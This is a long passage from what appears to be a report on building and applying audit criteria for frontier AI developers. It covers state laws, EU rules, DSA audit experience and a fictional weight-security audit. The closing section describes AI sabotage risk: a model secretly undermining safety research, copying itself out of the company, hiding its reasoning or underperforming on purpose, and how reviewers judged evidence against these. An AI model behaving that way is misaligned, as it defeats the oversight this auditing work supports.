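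The three states' clauses on model weights are identical, so one test can cover all three. A logging control from ISO/IEC 27001 supports those clauses because a log helps show that nobody moved the weights, but even a good log would not satisfy them by itself. A company rule that deletes access logs after 30 days is contrary to a criterion that requires a year of logs. The easiest mistake is to record "supports" as "equivalent", which lets a developer pass a demanding requirement with evidence for a less demanding one.

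*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) maps ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU AI Act onto eight shared subjects, including risk assessment, human oversight and security. The links are many-to-many, and a company-wide policy may conform to the ISO standard without meeting a legal duty that applies to one particular system. Dhiman links each combined control to its sources and its evidence, which is a good model for the auditor's record. The mapping is less useful for a frontier developer, because its legal part mostly covers the Act's rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Dhiman has not yet tested it in field studies, and acknowledges that all three documents only partially cover general-purpose models and agents.

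Gluck (2026) compares two American state laws in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks: six state bills, the European Code, the commitments companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. Four duties appear in all nine: to have a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to mitigate them. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for security measures. CSIS adds that Oxford researchers found a great deal of agreement between the European Code and the companies' own frameworks.

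None of these mappings connects all of the Code, the state laws, the ISO standards and an individual company's framework, so the auditor has to add the missing connections.

Agreement between these sources is not independent support, as with the expert-written criteria. CSIS attributes the agreement to parallel drafting that involved many of the same companies, academics and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Code.

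### Three rules for resolving conflicts

An auditor could put the law first, so that a legal duty outranks a standard or a promise. Alternatively, it could apply the strictest applicable rule or the most specific one. Deadlines for reporting incidents are a good test of these approaches because the deadlines differ. The Illinois and New York rows below follow the statutes as published by the Illinois General Assembly and the New York State Senate. The California row follows AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws. The European row follows CSIS.

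| Source | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| European Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Not compared |

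All three states also require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Imagine that at 9 a.m. on a Monday, a developer's staff learn enough to believe that thieves took a model's weights and used them in an attack that injured several people. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour rule does not apply. The staff confirm the facts at 9 a.m. on Friday, and the company reports to all three states at 8 a.m. the following Monday.

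The report is late in Illinois, where the 72 hours ran out on Thursday, but on time in California, with eight days to spare. Whether it is on time in New York depends on how the word "or" is read. The developer met the deadline by an hour if it may count from its own determination, but missed it by almost four days if the earlier event starts the clock.

Putting the law first doesn't help choose between the three deadlines, because all three are law. That rule works better when a law conflicts with a developer's promise, but it can still hide a breach. If the developer's framework promises a report within 24 hours, an auditor who applies the 72-hour deadline would accept a report made after two days, even though all three states require the developer to comply with its framework.

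The strictest rule is useful to the company's own staff, since reporting within 72 hours of a reasonable belief meets all three general deadlines. It is too strict for an auditor to apply, because missing that deadline is not a breach of California law. The auditor also has to compare when each deadline starts, as well as how long it is. In this example, a promise to report within 48 hours of confirmation would allow the company to wait until Sunday, even though 48 hours is shorter than 72.

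The word "applicable" also matters because a state's reporting duty doesn't always apply. New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. All three states also let a developer meet the reporting duty through a federal rule that the state has designated. The federal deadline then replaces the state one, and an auditor who still applied the state deadline would be enforcing a duty the developer no longer had.

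Choosing the most specific rule works poorly here, because New York's text has the most detail about when the reporting period starts, and that detail can be used to defend the late report. But specific wording helps the auditor design the test once they know which duties apply.

The sources differ more in what they count as an incident than in their deadlines. The three states' laws count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so none of them would require a report if the thieves had hurt nobody. The European Code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which would presumably include a theft of weights. A table that compared only deadlines would make the Code look more lenient than Illinois, even though Illinois wouldn't require a report of such a theft at all.

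The three rules work best together. If the developer can obey every applicable requirement by meeting the strictest one, the auditor should use the strictest as the working criterion and report the result separately for each source. The auditor then bases the test on the most specific wording. If the developer can't obey them all, a legal duty prevails over a standard or a promise, and the report should name the overridden requirement. If two laws contradict each other, the auditor needs a lawyer's opinion, because ranking the sources won't settle which law the developer may break.

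### Checking that the conflict exists

The auditor should check that sources actually conflict before trying to reconcile them. For example, the California, Illinois and New York statutes all now set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people. They would appear to conflict only if the auditor relied on Levi and colleagues, who give New York's threshold as 100.

The figure of 100 appears to come from New York's 2025 text. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of that version, quotes a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", for which the threshold was 100 deaths or serious injuries. The 2026 amendment repealed and replaced the whole article. The auditor's record should therefore cite the amendment, listed as Chapter 96 in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), and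 not just "the RAISE Act". Otherwise the auditor might apply the old threshold and wrongly exclude a risk to 70 people from the New York criteria.

Other comparisons have errors too. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day reporting deadline, so an auditor who relied on it would pass a report that arrived a week late. Gluck's chart lists loss of property among the results that make a loss of control reportable in California, but the enacted text mentions only death and bodily injury. An auditor who used the chart could fail a developer for not reporting something the law doesn't cover. These publications are otherwise careful and are a quick way to find the right clause, but the wording of the criterion has to come from the clause itself.

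### A worked example: unreleased model weights

Corvane is a fictional frontier developer that has signed the European Code and holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It claims that its unreleased models are safe from theft and tampering. The auditor finds five sources on the subject.

| Source | What it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | A duty to describe and follow practices that secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | How strong the practices must be |
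| European Code | A security goal that names the kinds of attacker; a register of every device and location that holds weights | The attackers' resources |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Limits on privileged access, separation of duties, logging | Which attackers the controls must stop |
| Corvane's framework | "No single employee can export the weights of an unreleased model" | Tampering; attacks from outside |
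| RAND's third security level | Ten skilled attackers, several months, up to $1 million | Which models need this level |

The state laws do not define "unreleased". The word could describe models that customers can't use yet, or weights that the company has never published. Under the first reading, the clause would stop covering a model once the company began selling access to it, even though its weights would be just as secret and worth stealing. The auditor therefore uses the second reading for its own criterion and says so in the report. But it applies Corvane's promise only to models that customers can't use yet, because the promise refers to an unreleased model.

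The merged criterion has four parts, and each must hold from 1 January to 30 June 2028 for all weights that Corvane has not published:

- A. A register listed every device and location that held the weights. This comes from the Code.
- B. Nobody could copy or change the weights without another authorised person's approval. The rule on copying comes from Corvane's promise. The auditor extended it to changes, because the state laws name tampering as a subject but set no test for it.
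- C. Corvane logged every attempt to copy or change the weights and kept the log for the whole period. The logging comes from ISO/IEC 27001, and the auditor added the retention rule.
- D. The controls would probably have stopped attackers at RAND's third level. The Code supplies the kinds of attacker, and RAND supplies their resources.

The auditor required one approval besides the requester's own because Corvane promised only that no employee could act alone. Requiring two would have been safer, but the auditor would have needed another source to justify it.

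Each part needs a different kind of evidence.

| Part | Evidence needed for "met" | What the auditor finds at Corvane | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The auditor's own search of the network and cloud accounts matches the register | The register lists three locations, but the search finds a copy on a fourth, a server for fixing software faults | Not met |
| B | Access settings at every location; failed attempts by the auditor to copy and to change weights alone; an approval for every change to the stored files | Three locations pass, but any of six engineers could copy the weights from the fourth alone | Not met |
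| C | The full log, extracted by the auditor, with the auditor's own attempts in it | The fourth server keeps its log for only 30 days | Not met |
| D | A design review of every known route, and an attack exercise with its hours and methods on record | The testers reach the fourth server on the ninth day with an engineer's stolen password | Not met |

The auditor also wants to know whether anyone took the weights. The copy had been on the fourth server since March, but the log covers only the last 30 days, so the finding for the earlier weeks is "could not determine". If Corvane had refused the search, part A would have had the same finding, because reading a register can't establish that it is complete. If the testers had failed everywhere, the auditor could have reported part D as met only by also stating the testers' hours and routes.

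### Why law, standards and safety need separate conclusions

The forgotten server leads to several conclusions about Corvane.

| Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Did Corvane publish a description of its security practices, as the state laws require? | Yes |
| Did it comply with its own framework, as they also require? | No, because one engineer could export the weights alone |
| Did it follow the European Code's measure on the register? | No |
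| Does it still hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate? | Yes, but the certificate's scope leaves out the fourth server |
| Were the weights secure? | No |

If Corvane's framework instead promised only "appropriate access controls", the answer to the second question would change from "no" to "no finding possible", but the six engineers could still copy the weights. Conversely, a developer that guards its weights well but publishes a framework revision after 40 days instead of 30 has broken the law without making a theft any more likely.

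This is partly by design. A California State Assembly committee noted that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, describes an extreme case in which a company could comply by writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.

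Dhiman makes the same point about certificates, arguing that treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance is a category error with consequences for liability. It can also be an error to infer a system's legal status from measurements. Dhiman gives the example of software that ranks medical scans for a radiologist to review. The AI Act classes this software as high-risk, and would still do so if measurements showed that little risk remained. Dhiman therefore records the legal, organisational and measured verdicts side by side instead of averaging them.

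Legislators can make compliance with one source count towards another. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would do this for developers that already have a similar safety protocol. It would deem them compliant with one of its duties if they agreed to follow the safety and security requirements under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Where the law has no such clause, an auditor who treats two sources as interchangeable is making a legal decision that isn't the auditor's to make.

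### From separate findings to an overall result

Readers will still want to know whether the developer passed. Suppose the audit has 12 criteria, counting the four parts on weights as one, and Corvane meets the other 11.

If every criterion must pass, Corvane fails. This is simple, and no amount of good paperwork can make up for the server. But Corvane would fail just as completely if the twelfth criterion were about listing the languages a model supports. The rule also magnifies the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor wrongly fails a compliant developer on 5 percent of criteria, and the mistakes are independent, a developer that meets all 12 still has a 46 percent chance of failing:

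1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

A long list makes this worse, so the rule gives everyone involved a reason to write few criteria and easy ones.

A weighted score depends on the weights chosen. If all 12 criteria count equally, Corvane scores 92 percent, even though any of six engineers could take its newest model home. If the auditor makes model-weight security worth a quarter of the total and sets the pass mark at 80 percent, Corvane scores 75 percent and fails. But each of the other 11 criteria is then worth about 6.8 points, so a developer with perfect security that fails three record-keeping criteria scores 79.5 percent and also fails, not far above Corvane.

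Weighting the criteria differently would move the problem without solving it, because adding up points assumes that strength in one area offsets weakness in another. That assumption fails for the security of model weights. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so several of the 11 passes are irrelevant to what the thief can do.

A safety case can represent this dependence. It starts with a claim, such as "this model will not contribute to a catastrophe", and divides it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence. For a model that could help someone make a weapon, the argument needs both of these to be true: users can't get past the safeguards, and nobody can steal the weights. In rough terms:

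yearly risk ≤ risk through the product + (chance of theft × chance that the thief causes a catastrophe)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of a catastrophe through the product is 1 in 1,000, the chance of theft is 1 in 10, and the chance that a thief causes a catastrophe is 1 in 20. The total risk is about 0.001 + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.006, or 0.6 percent. Theft, which the twelfth criterion covers, accounts for five-sixths of that. Halving the risk through the product lowers the total to 0.55 percent, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 0.35 percent.

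Under the same structure, the claim about catastrophe may hold despite the failure on security if thorough tests show that the model can't help with a weapon, even after the further training a thief might give it. Corvane would still get an adverse conclusion on security.

Safety cases also have weaknesses. The developer usually writes them, often when it already wants to release the model, and a well-written argument can hide a missing step. Corvane's safety case would probably have described the three registered locations in convincing detail. Two auditors may also disagree about whether an argument holds, and readers can't easily compare one company's argument with another's.

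A mixture is probably best. Before the audit, the auditor uses the structure of a safety case to work out which criteria everything else depends on, and a failure on any of those decides the relevant conclusion. The auditor lists the remaining findings one by one, without a total. For Corvane, the auditor would give an adverse conclusion on weight security, report that the claim about catastrophe is no longer supported, and list the 11 criteria the company met. This is less convenient than a percentage, but a customer or a regulator can see what to worry about.

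### Naming a tolerable risk and leaving the means to others

Some people think a government should specify the level of risk the public will tolerate and license private bodies to decide how developers meet it. This would avoid most of the work of combining sources, because the auditor would have a single top-level criterion and would treat everything else as evidence of whether the developer meets it.

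The proposal is attractive because elected officials would decide how much risk the public accepts, and private bodies could replace an outdated test within weeks. It would also fill a gap in the current state laws, which set no maximum level of risk for developers.

It is difficult to measure whether companies meet a very low limit on risk. Suppose a government tolerates a 1 in 100,000 chance per company per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. Confirming this from experience with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 50,000 years for six companies. This estimate uses the rule that dividing three by the number of trials gives an upper limit on the risk.

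An assessor must therefore build the figure from parts, such as the chance that somebody attempts an attack, the chance that the safeguards fail and the chance that the attack then works. If each of the three could be ten times too high or too low, a central estimate of one in a million could be anything from one in a thousand to one in a billion. The government's limit falls inside that range, so a strict private body and a lenient one could examine the same developer honestly and reach opposite verdicts. Aviation regulators can work with small probabilities because engineers have decades of failure records for aircraft parts, but frontier AI has no comparable records. Better incident reports would help a little, and Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

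This objection rules out using a risk level to certify that a developer is safe, but not using one to show that it is unsafe. Corvane's invented total of 0.6 percent is 600 times the limit. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the company's risk would still be six times the limit. If a government names a tolerable level, an auditor could put it at the top of the safety case and report "not met" when the estimate exceeds it by more than any plausible error. When the estimate is closer to the limit, the auditor would have to report "could not determine" for the risk level and rely on criteria it can test, such as how long skilled attackers took to reach the weights.

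## Fixing the criteria before the audit and changing them afterwards

After combining the sources into one set of criteria, the auditor should fix that set in a dated plan before opening the developer's files. European law already requires this of auditors of large online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online services, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for those audits, requires the auditor to design its criteria, materiality threshold and tests before performing any audit procedure, and to describe that design and every later change in its report.

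### What the plan contains

A plan for Corvane, the fictional developer with the forgotten server, might have these entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Nobody could copy or change unpublished weights without another authorised person's approval |
| Evidence threshold | Access settings at every location, and failed attempts by the auditor to copy and change weights alone |
| Materiality | Any unapproved copy changes the conclusion; up to five late log entries do not, unless they share a cause |
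| Scope | All weights Corvane has not published, from 1 January to 30 June 2028 |
| Exclusions | Attacks by leading state agencies, because the auditor cannot imitate them |
| Changes | The lead auditor proposes them, and a colleague who has seen no results approves them; Corvane may comment but not veto |

The European Commission lets auditors express materiality in words or numbers, and counts departures "individually or aggregated". Five late log entries may be trivial individually, but they are material together if they all hide transfers by the same administrator.

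The plan should record who asked for each exclusion. Readers will judge an untested data centre differently if the developer asked the auditor to leave it out. The European rules also require a written contract that lists the duties under audit, the timetable and a procedure for disputes. The auditor attaches the contract to its report, so readers can see what the auditor agreed not to do.

### The comparison with pre-registration

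A scientist who pre-registers a study deposits a dated plan before collecting data. It states the hypothesis, the sample size, the outcome the scientist will measure and the statistical test. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. If a treatment has no effect at all, a researcher who measures 20 independent outcomes still has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one result that passes the usual 5 percent test:

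1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An auditor can also choose among several measures. Suppose a poor filter has a one in five chance of looking adequate on each of five independent measures. An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing the results could find a favourable one 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵).

One difference between an audit and a scientific experiment is that the developer being audited may read the plan and prepare for it. To limit this, the auditor can publish the requirements and keep the rest of the plan confidential. The auditor can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full plan, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator can later check the plan against the fingerprint.

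Unplanned discoveries can also carry more weight in an audit than in science. A pattern that a researcher notices afterwards is weak evidence, because any large dataset contains chance patterns, and the researcher needs new data to confirm it. But an auditor that finds the newest model's weights on an unlisted server has observed a breach directly and can report it as a finding without a second study, whether or not it planned to look there. If the auditor instead notices an unplanned statistical pattern, such as a filter that seems weaker in Portuguese, it should run a new test with fresh prompts.

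### Following what turns up

A plan covers only what the auditor thought of at the start, so AEF-1 calls for evaluators to control their own methods, as do Brundage and colleagues. The European Commission also requires auditors to update their analysis of the risks as evidence comes in, and to adapt their methods when they have reasonable doubts about what the company told them. Those doubts can come from the auditor's own scepticism, from outside reports or from events during the audit.

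The European rules require auditors to disclose changes but don't forbid any particular change, so an auditor could apparently relax a criterion mid-audit and comply by reporting it. A frontier AI audit needs a stricter rule. The auditor may add a test or criterion at any time if it dates the addition, gives the reason, records which results it already knew, and reports the addition separately. It may never lower a threshold after learning a result that will be judged against it.

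| What happens | What the auditor may do | What the report shows |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds weights on a fourth server | Extend the planned tests to that server | The results with and without it |
| Staff mention an internal agent that the plan omits | Add a criterion from a law or promise that already bound the developer | A finding marked as added |
| The model scores 43 against a limit of 40 | Investigate further, but leave the limit alone | Not met |
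| The model scores 38, and the auditor now thinks 40 is too lenient | Propose a lower limit for the next audit | Met, with the auditor's concern |
| A third of the test questions turn up in the training data | Replace the test and keep the limit | "Could not determine" on the old test, then the new result |

At Corvane, the entry for the server might read: "9 July 2028. Extended the tests for parts B, C and D to the debugging server. Reason: the search for part A found unregistered weights there. Results already known: part A, and part B at the three registered locations." The list of known results is the most useful part because it lets a reader judge whether the auditor made the change with a particular result in mind.

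The rule also stops the auditor from making a criterion stricter after the fact. It is unfair to fail a developer for breaking a limit that nobody had set during the period under review. If no law, standard or promise already covered the problem, the auditor should report it as an observation, however serious it is.

Honest mistakes are harder to handle. Suppose the auditor meant to copy a limit of 45 from the developer's framework but typed 40, and the model scored 43. The auditor should report "not met" against the written limit, then explain the error and give the result under the correct figure. This is awkward, but an auditor who could quietly correct the plan could present any convenient change as a correction.

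Brundage and colleagues want companies to have structured opportunities to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. At that stage, Corvane could show that the file on the fourth server was a dummy, but it could not argue that one server is immaterial, because the plan had already defined what counts as material.

### Which criteria to publish and which tests to hide

Publishing a criterion does little harm when a developer can satisfy it only by doing what the auditor wants. If Corvane reads the rule on approvals and installs a system that enforces it, the weights are safer. The danger comes when a criterion relies on a proxy, such as using the refusal rate on 400 harmful requests to represent the model's behaviour on all harmful requests. A developer that trains on those 400 can raise the rate without making the model any safer, as Goodhart's law predicts.

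The auditor can therefore publish the requirement, the pass mark, the attacker's assumed resources and the materiality threshold. It should withhold the test questions, the attack prompts, the sampling method and the dates of unannounced checks. A regulator or a second auditor should see the withheld material, because otherwise nobody outside the audit could tell how hard the test was.

Developers can game a published boundary by staying just outside it. If a criterion covers every model that more than 100 employees can use, a developer can avoid it by giving only 100 employees access. The auditor could test a few models just below the threshold and report the results as observations.

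Test questions can also stop being secret after one use, because developers usually run the model on their own computers and may end up with every question in their logs. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had undisclosed access to the questions and many of the answers. The paper points out that selection can invalidate a test even if the developer never trains on it. For example, a company could release whichever version of its model did best on the leaked questions.

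An auditor can measure how much less reliable a test has become since it was first used. It writes 400 harmful requests, splits them randomly into two halves, uses one half this year and keeps the other secret. Next year it runs both. If the model refuses 198 of the 200 reused requests but only 164 of the 200 held-back ones, the 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should rely on the 82 percent refusal rate from the held-back half, then retire both halves.

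### What happened in the European platform audits

The DSA's broadest duties resemble those a frontier AI auditor encounters. Articles 34 and 35 require a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, such as harm to minors or to public debate, and to take reasonable measures against them, but neither article defines how much risk is too much.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 19 services and 178 obligations. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

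#### Missing benchmarks

Auditors were supposed to set the criteria. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY copied the text of the law into the criteria space of its report on Facebook and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. EY's contract with Meta said that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Under Meta's definitions, 72 hours is "timely" for handling a complaint, and a user counts as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven infringements in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no instance of EY explaining why one of Meta's definitions was inadequate.

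Holznagel blames the auditors more than the regulation, arguing that the law itself is the criterion and that auditors have to interpret it. But the regulation probably deserves some of the blame, because it requires the company to send its benchmarks first and the auditor to base the criteria on them. If the company meets its own benchmark and the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the regulation calls for a conclusion of "positive with comments", which is still a pass. The regulation therefore creates the same circularity problem as developers' frameworks.

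#### Differences between auditors

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four first-round reports on the same duties, including the duty to let users change how the platform recommends content. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings, while for Facebook and Instagram it checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. KPMG said it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the period.

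Another duty bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY accepted the ages that Facebook users stated. It reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but EY gave no method or figures.

Where TikTok's auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, it gave negative conclusions, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. With no agreed evidence threshold, the platform with the more candid auditor looked worse. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better methods. They also want auditors to test platforms with simulated users, which is their own field of research. Still, the differences between EY's reports are hard to explain except by the lack of a shared threshold.

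#### Disclaimed conclusions

In the first round, auditors gave no conclusion on the main risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was already investigating them. Holznagel lists 14 provisions that EY skipped for Facebook and six that KPMG skipped for TikTok. The firms reasoned that the Commission might hold contrary evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of audit firms, had advised its members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases.

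This reasoning is too broad, since an auditor never sees all the evidence. FTI Consulting audited X during an open investigation and found that it had broken two of the risk duties. X declined to carry out the recommendations, then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the coalition, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. As Albert notes, European law doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and some audit regimes require rotation. But a frontier developer could also replace its auditor after a harsh report. A contract could at least require the new auditor to apply the old criteria for one more year and explain any finding that differs.

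In its investigation of Meta, the European Commission has since preliminarily found that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 3 December 2026). The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the finding, which concerns the same risk duties on which EY had declined to conclude.

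#### The later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services in the second round. The share of positive conclusions on individual obligations rose from 72 to 79 percent, and the share of negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. KPMG, itself a DSA auditor, found that the reports still disclosed testing methods inconsistently. Without stable criteria, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the platforms and how much from more lenient auditing.

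Specific duties were much easier to pass than open-ended ones. Auditors reached a positive conclusion without comments 87 percent of the time on the duty to keep the records of a risk assessment, but only 30 percent of the time on the duty to take reasonable measures against the risks. They were unable to conclude on reasonable measures another 17 percent of the time.

Nineteen of the 23 services still got a negative overall opinion, because a single failure can decide the result under the regulation. Auditors also treated similar situations differently. X had no negative conclusion on any obligation but got a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditor for Facebook and Instagram responded to the same problem by giving no overall opinion.

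The scope also changed between rounds. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits*, an article in Compact, explains that the 2025 audits partly covered a code of conduct on hate speech. Of the seven platforms that had signed it, five included the results, TikTok did not, and X did not report on each commitment. A common start date for each addition, applied by every auditor, would have prevented these differences.

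The third round is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running and rejected the platform's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks. The guidelines have given auditors a firmer standard than a company's own definition, though FTI had already shown that an auditor can reach a negative conclusion without them by interpreting the law.

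These rules will soon apply to a frontier developer's product. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, with extra duties from the end of December 2026 (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) lists independent audits among the duties at this level. Under the regulation's timetable, the first report should be complete by about the end of 2027. It will cover compliance with the DSA, so it won't replace an audit of OpenAI's model weights or its tests for dangerous abilities.

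### When a finding expires

Solarova and colleagues studied TikTok features that explained why a user was seeing a video, and some of these features had disappeared by the time they wrote their paper. An audit finding can go out of date just as fast. The auditor should therefore attach conditions to each finding and mark it "lapsed" when one fails. "Lapsed" means that the old evidence no longer shows the system is safe, though it may still be, so it is different from "not met".

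Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The table shows a possible schedule based on these recommendations, with illustrative intervals.

| Finding | What voids it | Routine recheck |
|---|---|---|
| The head of safety can stop a release | A new person in the post; a new rule on who may overrule them | Every year |
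| No one person can copy the weights | A new storage location; a change to the approval system; a break-in | Every quarter, with a daily automatic search for unregistered copies |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Further training; new tools; a better elicitation method | At each new version, and every six months |
| Skilled attackers failed to bypass the safeguards in 200 hours | A change to the filters; a published way around them | Automated attacks daily, expert attacks every quarter |

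A finding can become outdated even if the developer changes nothing. Manheim and colleagues observe that a model that can write programs may pose no biological risk today but become dangerous when better biological design software appears. They also cite AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that linked several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Earlier audits of the models had not tested for this.

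Instead of letting every change void a finding, the auditor can require a short standard test after each update and set a limit on how far the score may move. A developer with 1,200 release decisions a year makes more than three a day, so findings voided by every change would typically lapse within a day.

Each updated version must be compared with the version the auditor tested. Suppose the tested version scored 22, the limit for release is 40, and a rise of more than five points voids the finding. Ten updates that each add two points would take the score to 42, but none would void the finding if staff compared each version only with the one before. If they compared each version with the tested one, the third update would void the finding at a score of 28, while the model was still well below the limit.

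### Who should maintain the criteria

Standards bodies have an open process and members in many countries, but ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, which is far too slow for tests of models. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new model and then gained the ability to interpret and create images. Standards bodies are better suited to stable subjects such as access control.

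A dedicated board could work faster. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, citing independent bodies in aviation, nuclear energy, accounting and medicines. They think industry-led standards lack credibility and regulation often turns into a static barrier. They would rather empower the board than write standard audit procedures. This goes too far, because a developer can't prepare for criteria that exist only in a board's judgement. The board could publish numbered versions twice a year, with emergency amendments in between, and each audit could apply the version in force when its period began.

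Brundage and colleagues prefer an oversight body modeled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could also investigate an audit firm that passed every developer, or ask why a developer had dismissed a critical auditor. However, the PCAOB writes rules for auditors, while the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that companies follow. A body modeled only on the PCAOB would supervise frontier AI auditors without setting any criteria for developers. Either kind of board would need firm rules on conflicts of interest, because its experts would come from a small field in which many people have worked for the developers.

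Government agencies have the best claim to decide how much risk is tolerable, and companies pay attention to what they publish, as the guidelines on minors showed. But those guidelines appeared almost two years after the first audited period began in August 2023. Agencies in different states could also issue conflicting criteria. Manheim and colleagues point to medicines, where inconsistent national standards have caused needless duplication and harmed consumers, especially in poorer countries.

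Audit firms could probably write the criteria fastest, but the European Contact Group's advice is a good reason not to leave the job to them. That advice reduced the firms' own exposure to liability and left readers without conclusions on the most disputed duties.

Dividing the work among several bodies seems better than giving it all to one. An agency would set the acceptable level of risk, a board would maintain the tests and evidence thresholds, and standards bodies would take over criteria that had stopped changing. Until a board exists, auditors can publish their plans with the secret material removed, so the next auditor can start from wording that another auditor has tried.

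## What recent audits accepted as evidence

The closest things to a frontier AI audit so far are METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. METR is a California nonprofit that tests frontier models. It had no accepted criteria to work from, so how it treated each piece of evidence shows the standards a competent reviewer applies in practice.

### The 2025 review of sabotage risk

In October 2025, Anthropic published an assessment of what it calls sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might quietly weaken safety research or copy itself out of the company. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR checked that conclusion for two models, Claude Opus 4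 and 4.1, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Brundage and colleagues, a group that includes METR staff, count METR's review among the first audits at AAL-1.

Anthropic relied on three claims about Opus 4: that it was unreliable at complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. For each claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It graded flaws as minor, significant or critical. A critical flaw was one likely to change the main conclusion, a standard close to an auditor's test of materiality.

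These questions test the quality of an argument, but they don't set a level of risk at which METR would have disagreed. In its summary, METR agrees that the risk is "low", but its detailed conclusion says "very low", and the review doesn't define the boundary between the two.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below the company's autonomy threshold. METR also interviewed key employees. The table shows how it treated some of the evidence.

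| Evidence from Anthropic | What it was meant to support | METR's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers to a checklist of assumptions | The tests were not misleading | Accepted, though METR could not publish the answers |
| An estimate of the increase in computing used for training | Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor | Accepted, and METR agreed that the figure should stay secret |
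| The model falls for tricks that get around its safeguards | The model can't carry out complex plans | Rejected as almost irrelevant to ability |
| "Very significant efforts" to train the model to perform reliably | The model would find it hard to underperform on purpose | Insufficient, because the training might have covered only short tasks |
| No sign of a deceptive motive in the model's written reasoning | The model has no hidden goals | Accepted only in part, because a model might not need to write such a motive down |

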